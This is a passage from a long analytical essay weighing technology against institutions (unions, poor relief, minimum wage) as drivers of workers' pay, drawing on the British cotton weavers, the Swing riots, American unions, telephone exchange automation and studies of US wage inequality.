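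The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book for the TLS (2023), found an inconsistency here. Acemoglu and Johnson write that technological change is "never enough by itself to raise wages". Forty pages later they write that American labour did well in the 1950s and 1960s because the technologies of the time created as many opportunities as they displaced. They could answer that unions were also strong in those decades, and that the second passage mentions only one of two necessary conditions. But because both conditions held at once, we cannot tell from this period whether both were necessary.

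### Cotton: from boom to collapse

The British cotton industry allows a closer test. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson follow it through two waves of machinery, first in spinning and then in weaving. Spinners turn raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. A machine called the mule, introduced in 1780, cut this to 2,000 hours, and by about 1795 improved versions had cut it to 300.

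Weavers still worked by hand, usually at home, and there were too few of them to weave all the cheap yarn. In their golden age, from about 1780 to 1800, some reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Weaving was easy to learn and required little equipment, so thousands of people took it up, including many who had lost spinning work to the machines. After riots in 1779, workers made no further attempt to stop the spinning machines. The labour historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond attributed this to how quickly the growing trade absorbed the people who had lost their work.

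The power loom then mechanised weaving too. The table gives figures compiled by the statistician George Henry Wood in 1910, and power loom counts from nineteenth-century reports. Pay is weekly, in old pence (12 to the shilling).

| | 1806 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 (1831) |
| Handloom weavers' pay | 240 | 99 | 75 (1830) |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 | 187,000 (1831) |
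| Factory workers' pay | 121 | 124 | |
| Power looms | almost none | 14,150 | 100,000 (1833) |

Between 1806 and 1820, weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that weavers' real pay fell by more than half over that period, to about a quarter of its golden-age peak. Factory workers' real pay changed little; Acemoglu and Johnson mention both a slight rise and a fall of about 10%. Average real pay across the cotton industry, the most innovative in the country, fell by about half.

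Several kinds of evidence indicate that weavers' real earnings fell. The exact weekly amounts are uncertain because weavers were paid by the piece and worked irregular hours, and those who petitioned Parliament had reason to exaggerate their distress. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average for the four foods fell from 281 pounds in 1797 to 1804 to 103 pounds in 1818 to 1825.

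It is less clear that the power loom caused this collapse. If the golden-age figure of 40 shillings (480 pence) is right, the best-paid weavers had lost half their income by 1806, when almost nobody used power looms. At Bolton, the rate for weaving muslin fell from 1800 onwards. Near Colne, a family of six that could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 could earn less than 27 in 1816, just after the wars with France ended. Power looms were still few in 1820. Even if each had done the work of three handlooms, they would have replaced about 42,000 weavers, while 240,000 still worked by hand.

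Crowding in the trade, rather than the power loom, could explain why handloom weavers' rates fell. The number of weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820, and people kept joining while rates fell. But power looms could lower the price of cloth without making most of it, and merchants could cite the competition when they cut rates. The power loom certainly caused the later decline of handloom weaving. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1850 only 40,000 handloom weavers were left.

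### What power can explain in cotton

Weavers had no more political power during the boom than during the collapse. Hardly any could vote in either period. Parliament passed a general ban on workers' combinations (early unions) in 1799 and 1800, about when weavers' pay began to fall, but older laws already forbade combinations in many trades. Weavers' pay kept falling after Parliament lifted the ban in 1824. The two waves of machinery must therefore have had opposite effects mostly because of the technology and the market around it. When spinning was mechanised, weaving was a large neighbouring trade still done by hand. By the time weaving was mechanised, spinning already ran on machines, and no other trade nearby was growing fast enough to take the weavers.

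Scott Morton (2024), in *Can Massive Technological Progress Hurt Workers?*, describes the thesis of *Power and Progress* as the claim that governance, rather than competition, determines whether innovation benefits society. For the weavers of the 1790s, the benefit came from competition. Merchants needed cloth and weavers could sell to someone else, so pay rose without any help from the law. Acemoglu and Johnson describe these weavers as closer to independent businesspeople than to employees, and that independence might be called a form of power. But it is not evidence that institutions decided the outcome, because it came from one machine and could be taken away by another.

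This comparison cannot show that institutions were unimportant, because they hardly differed between the cases compared. To find out whether institutions would have changed the effect of the power loom, we would need weavers who faced the same loom but had votes or a strong union. In 1808 Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weaving. A minimum wage might have kept newcomers out of the trade and protected those already in it, or it might have led manufacturers to buy power looms sooner.

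Institutions are a more plausible explanation for what happened in the factories. Productivity there rose enormously, yet workers' real pay grew little between about 1820 and 1850. Courts could punish workers for organizing, but nobody enforced the ban on such combinations against factory owners, who agreed not to hire people who had left another employer in the area. Such an arrangement would let owners keep most of the gains from a machine.

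But factory owners could also recruit from a very large pool of poor people. An employer who paid 124 pence in 1820 had little need to offer more while 240,000 weavers were earning 99. A City Journal review of *Power and Progress* argues that other workers hold wages down, since someone is always willing to do the job for less. This describes Lancashire in 1820 quite well, though as a general account of wages it leaves out employers' power. Factory pay began to improve around 1850, when almost no handloom weavers were left. That timing fits a shortage of labour at least as well as it fits political reform.

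Factories changed working conditions as well as pay. In *The Making of the English Working Class*, the historian E. P. Thompson, the other person named in Acemoglu and Johnson's title, described families who worked together around the loom and stopped to eat when they chose. Factory workers had long hours under close supervision, and many were women and children, whom owners found cheaper and easier to control. Tens of thousands of weavers kept working at home for less than a factory paid. Some preferred their independence, but owners may not have wanted to hire grown men, so the difference in pay doesn't reliably measure how much the weavers valued their freedom. Hours, discipline and child labour are also the conditions that the law could have changed most directly without changing the machines.

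Events in the cotton industry may also have changed the mind of David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day. In 1817 he saw no threat to workers from machinery, and in 1819 he told Parliament that it did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* announcing that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change". Acemoglu and Johnson believe that the weavers' distress persuaded him. He had joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief in 1819, the year troops broke up a huge demonstration for political reform in Manchester. This is an inference from dates, since Ricardo never gave his reason. His revised argument was about the demand for labour, not bargaining or votes, so it is better evidence against the productivity bandwagon than for the importance of institutions.

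### Did British wages stagnate?

Most British workers were not in cotton, and economic historians dispute what happened to real wages across the country. They largely agree on how many shillings people earned but disagree about prices, above all the price of bread. Gregory Clark inferred the bread price from the price of wheat, because he suspected that the quality of loaves had changed. Robert Allen used recorded shop prices for a loaf whose quality was fixed by law, and otherwise stayed close to Charles Feinstein's earlier work. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen. In 2023, Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda instead built a national series from farm wages, adjusted for the population of each county. The table shows each estimate of the rise in real wages.

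| Estimate | 1770–1833 | 1815–1851 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, with Allen's prices | 8% | |
| Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, with Clark's prices | 13% | |
| Feinstein | 21% | 21% |
| Allen | | 25% |
| Clark | 40% | 51% |

All of the wage series show little or no increase until well into the 1810s. After that, whether wages lagged behind output depends on the series. If wages rose 40% by 1833 while output per worker rose 46% by 1840, workers kept up fairly well and Engels' pause nearly disappears. If wages rose 8%, most of the growth went elsewhere. Acemoglu and Johnson make a good case for Allen's bread prices, which come from actual sales, but much of the national argument still depends on the choice of price index. The weavers' losses are large on either index.

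Even if output did grow faster than wages, a shift of power need not be the cause. Nicholas Crafts, whom the economist Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion's *Book review*, estimated that real wages rose about 12% between 1770 and 1820, and output per worker about 16%. By his figures, profits grew from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but at the expense of landowners' rents, and labour's share changed little. If so, British workers were poor mainly because productivity was growing slowly. Crafts's comparison ends in 1820 and Frey's in 1840, so both may be right if the gap opened mostly after 1820. The gap would then have opened after the worst of the collapse in weavers' pay, and the two events would need separate explanations.

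Part of the gap also arose from what workers bought. Machines made cloth cheaper, but in Allen's index clothing makes up only 8% of a working family's budget and food more than 70%. Output per worker, measured in cloth, could therefore rise a good deal without making bread much easier to buy.

Population growth is another possible explanation for workers' slow gains, besides technology and institutions. England's population about doubled between 1760 and 1830. Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on technology and growth, attributes the slow rise in living standards partly to this growth and partly to war and bad harvests. He and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working life to reflect the growth in productivity. Seabright also points to population in the Middle Ages, when Acemoglu and Johnson believe a small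 elite took most of the gains from better farming. Peasants' real wages in western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death killed much of the workforce, and fell again over a century later as the population recovered.

Acemoglu has an answer to the medieval example. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), he and James Robinson argued that the same plague weakened serfdom in western Europe, while lords in the east, where towns were weaker, tightened it. If they are right, institutions changed how a labour shortage affected peasants. Institutions could change the effects of new technology in the same way, but this example involves a disease.

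### Are the two kinds of technology read off from the results?

Frey's history depends on distinguishing technology that replaces workers from technology that enables them. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, objected in its review of *The Technology Trap* that he uses wages to make this distinction. When workers struggle, he concludes that technology was replacing them, and when they prosper, he concludes that it was enabling them. The review compares the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth that let one man and two boys do the work of eighteen men and six boys, with Ford's assembly line, which cut the time to assemble a car from about twelve hours to one and a half. Both reduced the labour required by seven eighths, but Frey places the gig mill in his replacing age and the assembly line in his enabling age.

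One could reply that Ford sold so many more cars that it needed more workers, but then the label describes the market for cars, and nobody could have assigned it by inspecting the assembly line. Spinning machines are hard to label for the same reason, because they replaced people who spun at home and enabled weavers to earn more. The label makes sense only for a machine's effect on a particular group of workers at a particular time. A better reply would be to classify technologies without looking at wages, for example by counting the new occupations that each one brought. Researchers can do that, but Frey mostly does not in his narrative.

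Smith makes the same complaint about Acemoglu and Johnson. They credit the telegraph with creating jobs for operators, although it also replaced messengers, but blame modern communications for sending work abroad. They praise American firms for using machinery to make up for a lack of skilled workers, which is roughly what British mill owners did. City Journal's review of *Power and Progress* adds that cheap cloth must have created jobs for machine builders, shopkeepers and dockworkers, just as railways did. However, Acemoglu and Johnson find little sign that real pay rose for builders, farmworkers or miners while cotton was mechanising. This suggests that the spillovers from textiles were small, though war and population growth could have hidden them.

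City Journal's review of Frey argues that child labour better explains the two periods. By the 1830s children made up half of the textile workforce, and spinning machines had been designed for them. The review argues that adults would have had more bargaining power and might have obtained part of the gains. It also cites Frey's own suggestion that the Factory Acts, by making children more expensive to employ, encouraged mill owners to adopt steam power, which required more skilled operators. FEPS, from the other side of politics, also notes that conditions began to improve when Britain restricted child labour.

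Both reviews thus propose an institutional explanation, in which the law influenced who worked the machines and perhaps which machines firms bought. If this is right, adult pay should have risen soonest in the mills that had relied most on children. The national figures cannot confirm that, and the slow growth of factory pay until 1850 suggests that any benefit was small or late.

### Did anyone choose the technology?

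FEPS's main objection is that Frey treats technology as given. On that view, governments can only reduce the harm to workers, through retraining, relocation vouchers and income support. Yet Frey himself quotes the historian Jane Humphries, who found that manufacturers sought inventions that would let them bypass skilled craftsmen and their resistance. LSE's reviewer similarly asks why enabling technology gave way to replacing technology after 1980, and finds very little in the book about Margaret Thatcher, Ronald Reagan or laws against unions.

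*How Progress Ends* (2025) partly answers this objection. Frey argues that decentralised societies are better at discovering new technologies, because inventors turned down by one backer can try another, while capable bureaucracies are better at spreading technologies that already exist. In this account, institutions affect what people invent as well as what they adopt, and their effect depends on the state of technology. But Frey is now explaining the growth of nations rather than the fortunes of workers, and he writes mainly about states, bureaucracies and competitive markets, much less about unions. The book therefore strengthens his case that institutions shape technology, but it does not show that they shape what a given technology does to wages.

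Acemoglu and Johnson insist that the harsh factories of the early nineteenth century "were choices". Smith replies that he could not find one example in *Power and Progress* of a union or government pushing a company onto a different technological path for the sake of workers. The unions that demanded training in the 1960s were adapting workers to machines that firms had already chosen. The Factory Acts may be a counterexample if they hastened the adoption of steam power, but the evidence for that is thin. Smith doubts that institutions can steer invention, though he accepts that they can change how its gains are shared, and he would rather raise workers' share afterwards through sectoral bargaining or wage subsidies.

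He also points out that China and Bangladesh industrialised with later versions of the same textile machines, and that wages soared in China while incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990. This is a serious problem for the view that the machines themselves made British workers poor. It does not help the institutional view much either, because China does not allow independent unions and Bangladeshi garment workers have weak ones. Both countries could sell to a vast world market, and sewing still needs many workers, so their situation resembles the weavers' golden age more than the collapse that followed.

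Dean Baker, an economist writing for the Washington research organisation CEPR, thinks that Acemoglu and Johnson do not take their argument far enough. They ask what would help workers claim a share of the gains, but treat the large incomes at the top as if the market alone had produced them. Baker attributes many of those incomes to law: patents and copyright, public guarantees for banks, and rules that shield doctors, but not factory workers, from foreign competition. In the early cotton industry, for example, Richard Arkwright, who defended his rights in spinning machinery, became immensely rich, while Samuel Crompton, who invented the spinning mule, died poor. In Baker's view, a study that measures only unions and welfare misses half of the institutions that divide the gains.

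A wider definition of power risks making the theory untestable. Smith notes that *Power and Progress* defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, so if two people want the same loaf, power determines who gets it. Under that definition, no outcome could count against the theory. The theory can be tested only if power means something we can observe before we know who gained, such as the right to vote or the share of workers covered by a union agreement.

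### What a few cases can establish

Arranged by technology and power, the main episodes leave a gap. The descriptions of technology in the table are Acemoglu and Johnson's.

| Episode | Technology | Workers' institutional power | Result for the workers most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton weavers, 1780–1800 | Creates work for them | Weak | Large gains |
| Cotton weavers, after 1806 | Replaces them | Weak | Large losses |
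| Britain after about 1850 | New tasks | Growing | Gains |
| United States, 1940 to about 1980 | Automation and new tasks | Strong | Gains |
| United States since about 1980 | Mostly automation | Declining | Losses for many |

No row combines powerful workers with technology that replaces them, the case that would show whether institutions can turn a loss into a gain. The guilds Frey describes come closest, and they used their power to keep machines out. The American dockworkers who bargained over containers are a more hopeful example, but they were one small and unusually well-placed group. In the other rows, workers gained where the technology was favourable, whether they were weak or strong.

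The weavers' fate disproves the idea that higher productivity promptly raises the pay of everyone in an industry. Narrative history can also show how power was used, as when mill owners agreed not to hire one another's workers. It is much worse at measuring how far that power changed the effect of a machine. The table has five rows and at least as many possible causes, including population, war, foreign demand and the supply of cheap labour, and there was no otherwise identical region where weavers had the vote to compare with Lancashire.

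Caprettini (2023), an economic historian sympathetic to the book, makes a related criticism in *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress*. He observes that a theory in which societies freely choose their technology is hard to refute, and that Acemoglu and Johnson mostly describe the paths that societies took. He suggests that more examples of paths not taken would have strengthened their claim. For cotton, one example would be a machine that made handloom weavers more productive at home, if inventors could have built it and mill owners had reason to reject it.

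## History measured: riots, poor relief and the rise of unions

No one can observe how Lancashire's weavers would have fared if they had had the vote. But some episodes left records for hundreds or thousands of places, so economists can compare those places instead of telling one country's story.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm labourers used to spend much of the winter threshing, or beating grain out of its husks with a flail. This work could provide half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh five times as much, and a water-driven one ten times as much. After 1810 these machines became cheaper and more reliable, and more farmers bought them. In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent, and more than 3,000 followed across 45 counties by 1832. Rioters broke machines, set fires, looted and attacked the authorities. The riots became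 known as the Swing riots because threatening letters were signed by an invented "Captain Swing". The army suppressed the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used 549 newspaper advertisements and official farming surveys to locate threshing machines, then matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. About 26% of parishes with a recorded machine had a riot, compared with 14% of those without one. After adjusting for population, distance from the first riot and other differences, they found that each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

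This simple comparison could understate or overstate the effect of machines on riots. Farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, and some unrecorded feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the amount of clay in a parish's soil as an instrument, meaning a variable that affected how many machines the parish had but, they argue, did not affect riots in any other way. Early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, and British farmers preferred to sow wheat on light soil because heavy clay was hard to work.

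A parish with only heavy soil is expected to have 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. If machines are the only link between soil and riots, dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives 6.4 riots per machine.

That figure is too large to take literally, because the records missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the records were equally incomplete everywhere, each recorded machine would represent about nine real ones, and the estimate would fall to about 0.7 riots per machine.

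The main threat to this result is that wheat districts may have been more restless for some other reason, such as a longer idle season. Caprettini and Voth found that heavy soil was unrelated to population density, to spending on the poor and to unrest before 1830. But a modest difference in earlier unrest between wheat districts and the rest would have been hard to detect, because they could find only 679 incidents, spread over seventy years and nearly 10,000 parishes.

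Caprettini and Voth then divided the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, each machine was associated with about a third as many extra riots as in the farther half. Labourers near a growing town could leave for other work, much as displaced spinners had once taken up handloom weaving. Within each half, soil predicts machines too weakly to serve as an instrument, so this result rests on the simple comparison, and they call it suggestive. If machines were recorded less accurately near towns, that alone would make the link with riots look weaker there.

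Enclosure, through which landowners turned common land into private farms, is closer to an institution than a nearby town, which is a feature of the market, because enclosure changed legal rights. Labourers who had kept a cow or a few sheep on the common lost that income. The link between machines and riots was markedly stronger where landowners had enclosed a lot of land before 1820. This is an interaction between a technology and something like an institution, in the direction that Frey, Acemoglu and Johnson would expect. But it too rests on the simple comparison, and the enclosure figures describe whole districts rather than single parishes.

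Riots are also an imperfect measure of what workers lost. A labourer who moved to Manchester did not riot at home, but may still have ended up poorer. People who lost equally may riot in one place and not another because they expect different treatment from the magistrates.

### Did poor relief make machines easier to accept?

Drawing on the riots, Voth told the American Economic Association that societies need welfare systems so that new technology can raise productivity without people losing out too much. His article with Caprettini does not test this claim, and England already had the most generous public assistance in Europe. Under the Old Poor Law of 1601, every parish had to tax property to support its poor. By the 1780s England spent 7.5 times as much per head on relief as France.

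Some contemporaries thought this spending helped the country to mechanise. In 1797 Sir Frederick Eden, who had surveyed the condition of the poor, acknowledged that machines threw industrious people out of work. He wanted relief to ease their hardship without holding back the machines. Frey similarly argues that compensating the losers made mechanisation easier.

The statistical support comes from *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (2013), in which the economists Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun assembled figures for 39 English counties at six dates between 1685 and 1815 and counted the food riots that followed each date. In their basic estimates, a county with substantially more relief per head (one standard deviation) had about half as many food riots in the following years.

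This result is fragile. Both relief and riots increased over time, so researchers need to compare counties within the same period. When Greif and Iyigun do this, the effect is statistically significant only if they leave out the last period. After 1815, counties with more relief had more food riots, although this comparison has only 39 observations. They suggest that relief had by then begun to increase the population, and with it the number of poor people. Alternatively, the counties in most distress after the wars with France may have both spent more on relief and had more riots.

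Even the earlier result concerns food riots, which were mostly about the price and supply of grain. Greif and Iyigun's list of 101 significant riots and protests between 1770 and 1806 includes 21 food riots and 13 protests against new technology. Protests over land and enclosure were more common where relief was higher. The evidence suggests that relief may have calmed hungry people in the eighteenth century, but it doesn't show that relief made people more willing to accept new machines.

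In *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations*, Greif and Iyigun (2012) looked for a more direct link by counting patents in each county. They reasoned that inventors would be bolder if poor relief protected them from ruin and made a violent reaction less likely. The weavers of Colchester, for instance, petitioned the king in 1733 to stop John Kay's flying shuttle, and Kay later moved to France.

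Counties with more poor relief had more patents, and the link was statistically significant in two of the three kinds of model. The number of earlier riots made no significant difference, so the results don't support the step that matters most for Frey's argument. The patents also record where an inventor lived, not where anyone used the machine. A county with many inventors may simply have had a larger tax base to support its poor.

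To test Frey's claim, one would check whether threshing machines caused fewer riots in parishes with generous relief than in those with meagre relief. The surviving data make this difficult, because Caprettini and Voth have relief spending for only 1,251 parishes. About 5% of all parishes had a recorded machine, so perhaps 65 of these would have had one, and those would then have to be split by how much they spent on relief.

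### The charge that relief caused the distress

Critics of the Old Poor Law thought it had created much of the poverty it was meant to relieve. Thomas Malthus argued that a labourer who could count on an allowance for each child had no reason to delay marriage. The extra children, he thought, would eventually add to the supply of workers and lower wages. A parliamentary committee added in 1817 that relief weakened the will to work. In 1834 Parliament replaced the old system with a harsher one, and payments fell sharply.

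If Malthus was right, an institution that protected displaced workers in one generation increased the competition for jobs in the next, and a researcher who looked only at the first few years would overstate its benefits. Later work partly supports him. The economic historian George Boyer found that relief was associated with higher birth rates in parishes in the late 1820s. Greif and Iyigun find the same for the early nineteenth century but the opposite for the preceding century. By one of their estimates, the population of a county with relief one standard deviation higher grew 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly in 1700 and 0.4 points faster in 1815. Perhaps parents at first needed fewer children because they could rely on the parish in old age.

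Faster population growth does not by itself show that relief lowered wages or encouraged idleness. Clark and Page, in *Welfare reform, 1834*, used the reform as a test, since local rules had varied greatly and the new law therefore changed much more in some places than in others. They found no evidence of the social costs that the reformers had blamed on relief. Relief also cannot easily explain the link between threshing machines and riots, because spending on the poor was about the same on light soils as on heavy ones.

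### Unions and the narrowing of American pay

American union membership rose from about 11% of non-farm employment in the late 1930s to about 30% in the early 1950s. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave most private-sector employees the right to organise and required employers to bargain with their unions. During the Second World War, a federal board protected unions in many firms in return for their promise not to strike. Pay differences narrowed so much in the 1940s that economists call the episode the Great Compression.

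For a long time nobody could study this closely, because the government's regular household survey did not ask about union membership until 1973. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, found the missing information in opinion polls. Gallup had asked since 1937 whether anyone in a household belonged to a union, and its polls, together with other surveys, gave them about 980,000 responses.

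Union households had incomes roughly 10 to 20% higher than similar non-union households, and the advantage was larger for less educated and non-white families. Callaway and Collins (2017), in *Unions, Workers, and Wages at the Peak of the American Labor Movement*, similarly found that around 1950 the union premium was largest for the lowest-paid. Because unions at their peak also recruited heavily among less educated workers, they raised the incomes of people who would otherwise have been near the bottom of the income distribution.

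Estimates of how much of the fall in inequality unions explain depend on the method. Farber and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. Comparing union and non-union households, they estimate that unions account for about 24% of its fall between 1936 and 1968. The estimate is 35% using national figures over time, and 14 to 17% using comparisons between states. The state comparisons also show no sign that unions reduced average income, which they might have done if hold-up had seriously discouraged investment.

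But unions may have grown fastest in states where inequality would have fallen anyway. Farber and colleagues therefore used two federal interventions that affected some states more than others: the recruitment that followed the Wagner Act, and wartime defence contracts, which came with pro-union rules. They estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in union density reduced the share of income going to the richest tenth by 6.2 points.

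Their ordinary comparison of states over the whole period implies a reduction of only about 0.4 points for the same rise in density. Unions may have been exceptionally effective in those years, or the contracts may also have reduced inequality by creating demand for less skilled workers. Farber and colleagues point out that Korean War defence spending, which did not promote unions, had no similar effect on inequality. They still advise extreme caution in applying the result to other periods.

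Collins and Niemesh (2018), in *Unions and the Great Compression of Wage Inequality in the United States*, compared 467 local areas. They had no local membership figures, so they calculated each area's exposure to unions from its mix of industries in 1940 and how much the share of workers in unions rose in those industries nationwide. For example, if half of an area's workers were in an industry where that share rose by 20 percentage points and half were in one where it rose by 4, the area's exposure would be 12 points.

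Pay inequality among men fell more in the more exposed areas. An extra 3.1 points of exposure (one standard deviation) was associated with a reduction in the gap between high and low pay equal to about a third of the average fall in the 1940s. Most of the change came from the lower half of the pay scale. The pattern was still visible in 1960, long after wartime controls had ended, and inequality also rose less in the more exposed areas between 1940 and 2000.

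The main difficulty is that unions grew most in metal manufacturing and transport, which the war also transformed. The result holds when Collins and Niemesh control for war contracts, the growth of each area's industries and changes in the demand for skill. But they do not try to separate the effect of unions from that of the National War Labor Board, which controlled wages and usually allowed larger increases for the lowest-paid. Their estimate therefore combines the effects of unions and government wage controls.

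### More pay, or a different effect of technology?

Both studies make it likely that unions narrowed pay differences in America, but neither shows that unions changed what machines did to workers, because neither measures machines. Farber and colleagues reason that every state had access to the same technology, so they can remove its influence by allowing each year its own effect on inequality. This works for technology that affects all states alike. But if a new machine widened pay differences less in states with strong unions, their method would include that interaction between unions and technology in a single average effect of unions.

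A similar problem arises with how Collins and Niemesh control for changes in the demand for skill, which they estimate from the growth and decline of whole industries. If new equipment inside metalworking plants had made less skilled men more productive, their measure would miss it, and pay gaps would be narrower in the areas with the most metalworking. Their estimates might then attribute the equipment's effect to unions. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit Acemoglu and Johnson's view that the equipment raised output and the union secured the workers' share of it.

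One relevant finding from Farber and colleagues is that the union premium stayed between about 10 and 20% from the 1930s to the present, although technology changed enormously. Suppose a non-union family earned $100 and a union family $115, and new machinery later doubled both incomes. The gap would grow from $15 to $30, but the premium would still be 15%, so union membership and technology would interact in dollars but not in percentages.

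A steady premium therefore gives little support to the idea that unions win their members a growing share of the gains from technology. It doesn't rule out a wider effect, since employers without a union may raise pay to avoid getting one, which would shrink the measured premium. The kinds of people who joined unions also changed a great deal over the period, which could hide a change in how much a union raised any one member's pay.

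### The telephone operators

The union studies lack a machine whose arrival researchers can date, but the automation of American telephone exchanges provides one. Around 1920, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. By 1940, the telephone company AT&T had installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, compares cities that automated in different years.

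The new equipment eliminated most of a city's operator jobs, but the young women who reached working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job than those in cities that still used operators. More of them became secretaries and typists, or worked in restaurants and other services. But Feigenbaum and Gross traced the women who were already operators from one census to the next and found that, ten years later, they were more likely than operators elsewhere to have a lower-paid occupation or no job at all. The main weakness of the comparison is that AT&T chose the order in which cities changed over, and may have started where office work was already growing.

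Institutions play little part in this explanation. Employers hired the new generation because they wanted more clerks and waitresses, not because a union or a law obliged them to. National reforms such as the Wagner Act applied in cities with and without the new switches, so they cannot explain the difference between the two groups of cities. For later cohorts, the episode supports those who emphasise technology and the market.

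Few of the older operators had a strong union, and the United States paid almost no unemployment benefits until the late 1930s. Retraining, a pension or a right to transfer might have prevented much of their loss. Feigenbaum and Gross show who needed help, but they can't show whether these protections would have worked, because they had no group of cities where operators had them.

### Which channels the comparisons reach

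Most of these studies compare places that differ in only their machines or only their institutions, but testing whether the effect of machines depends on institutions requires places that differ in both.

| Episode | What differs between places | What the study leaves out | Channel it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines | Machines, enclosure, nearby towns | Wages | Displaced workers |
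| Poor relief | Relief | Machines | Displaced workers, invention |
| American unions | Growth of unions | Machines | Division of the gains |
| Telephone exchanges | Machines | Unions and public support | Displaced workers |

The fate of displaced workers is the channel with the best evidence. The cases of the labourers near manufacturing towns and the young women in cities without operators both suggest that other work nearby can absorb much of the shock. This is a reason to doubt strong claims about how much institutions matter, although a government can affect how easily people reach such work. Only the enclosure result appears to show a change in legal rights altering the effect of a particular machine, and it measures anger rather than income.

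The American studies show that unions moved income towards lower-paid workers, but they do not show that unions won workers a larger share of what new machines produced. The only evidence on invention is the loose link between poor relief and patents.

The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting both slowed for decades in the areas where the Swing riots had taken place. The published article does not repeat this finding. If it is correct, labourers with no vote and no legal union still influenced which machines farmers bought, by making them dangerous to own.

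## Explaining US wage inequality: technology or institutions

Unions helped to narrow American pay differences in the 1940s, but the differences widened again from about 1980. Over the same years, union membership fell, the minimum wage lost much of its value to inflation, and computers and industrial robots spread. Economists usually work out how much each factor contributed by building a counterfactual, an estimate of what people would have earned if that factor had not changed.

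### Giving 1988 the unions of 1979

In *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) studied the period from 1979 to 1988, when inequality rose most sharply. They used a government survey that recorded the hourly wages of about 150,000 workers a year, and adjusted the 1988 data one feature at a time until the workforce resembled that of 1979.

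DiNardo and colleagues illustrate their method with men who had twelve years of schooling and 10 to 30 years of work experience. In 1979, 47% of these men had unionised jobs, and in 1988 only 35% did. To restore the 1979 level, they count each union worker of 1988 as 0.47/0.35, or 1.34 workers, and each non-union worker as 0.53/0.65, or 0.82 workers. This gives union wages more weight without changing anyone's wage. They attribute the difference between the actual and the reweighted spread of wages to the decline of unions. For the whole workforce, they calculate such weights from each person's schooling, experience, industry and other characteristics.

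The minimum wage lost 27% of its real value between 1979 and 1988, so many people in 1988 earned less than the 1979 minimum, adjusted for inflation. DiNardo and colleagues used a different method to study this change. They replaced the part of the 1988 wage distribution at or below the 1979 minimum with the same part of the 1979 distribution. They assumed that a higher minimum would not have eliminated any jobs or raised wages that were already above it.

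They then restored the 1979 mix of schooling, industries and other characteristics, and adjusted for changes in supply and demand for 32 groups of workers. The table shows how much of the rise in inequality each step removes. Inequality here is the standard deviation of the logarithm of wages, which measures how far apart wages are proportionally.

| Cause | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lower minimum wage | 25% | 30% |
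| Decline of unions | 14% | 3% |
| Schooling, experience, industry and other characteristics | 14% | 26% |
| Supply and demand | 22% | 19% |
| Unexplained | 24% | 21% |

The two institutions together account for 39% of the rise among men and 33% among women. Unions explain little of the rise among women because women's union membership fell much less than men's.

The shares differ greatly between the top and bottom of the pay scale. Among men, the lower minimum wage explains two thirds of the growth in the gap between the middle and the bottom, and none of the growth in the gap between the middle and the top. The decline of unions explains a third of the growth in the gap between the middle and the top, but it narrowed the gap between the middle and the bottom, because unions had mostly raised pay in the middle.

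The minimum-wage figures are also less certain than they appear in the table. The legal minimum in 1979 was $2.90, but suspiciously many people reported earning exactly $3.00, so DiNardo and colleagues used $3.00 as the cut-off. With $2.90, the minimum wage explains only 10% of the rise for men and 15% for women. However, they ignored the raises that a higher minimum might have brought to people just above it, which could make their estimates too low.

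Their check on an earlier period is more reassuring. Between 1973 and 1979 the minimum wage rose in real terms, union membership grew slightly, and wage inequality fell. Using the same method, they attribute 35% of the fall among men to the minimum wage and 26% to unions. These results suggest that the method does not simply attribute a general trend towards inequality to institutions.

The table has no separate line for technology. DiNardo and colleagues leave technological shocks that favour skilled workers in the unexplained part, though technology may also have influenced the supply-and-demand line. They also assign the extra union members in the counterfactual the pay that union members actually received in 1988, after nine years of new equipment. The calculation therefore takes as given how that equipment affected union and non-union pay, which is the subject of the dispute about institutions.

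### Employers who feared a union

In *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages* (2021), Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd extended the calculation to 2017 and added spillovers, which are an institution's effects on people it does not directly cover. For example, an employer may raise the pay of workers who earn just above the minimum wage to preserve differences between grades, or match union pay to discourage staff from organising.

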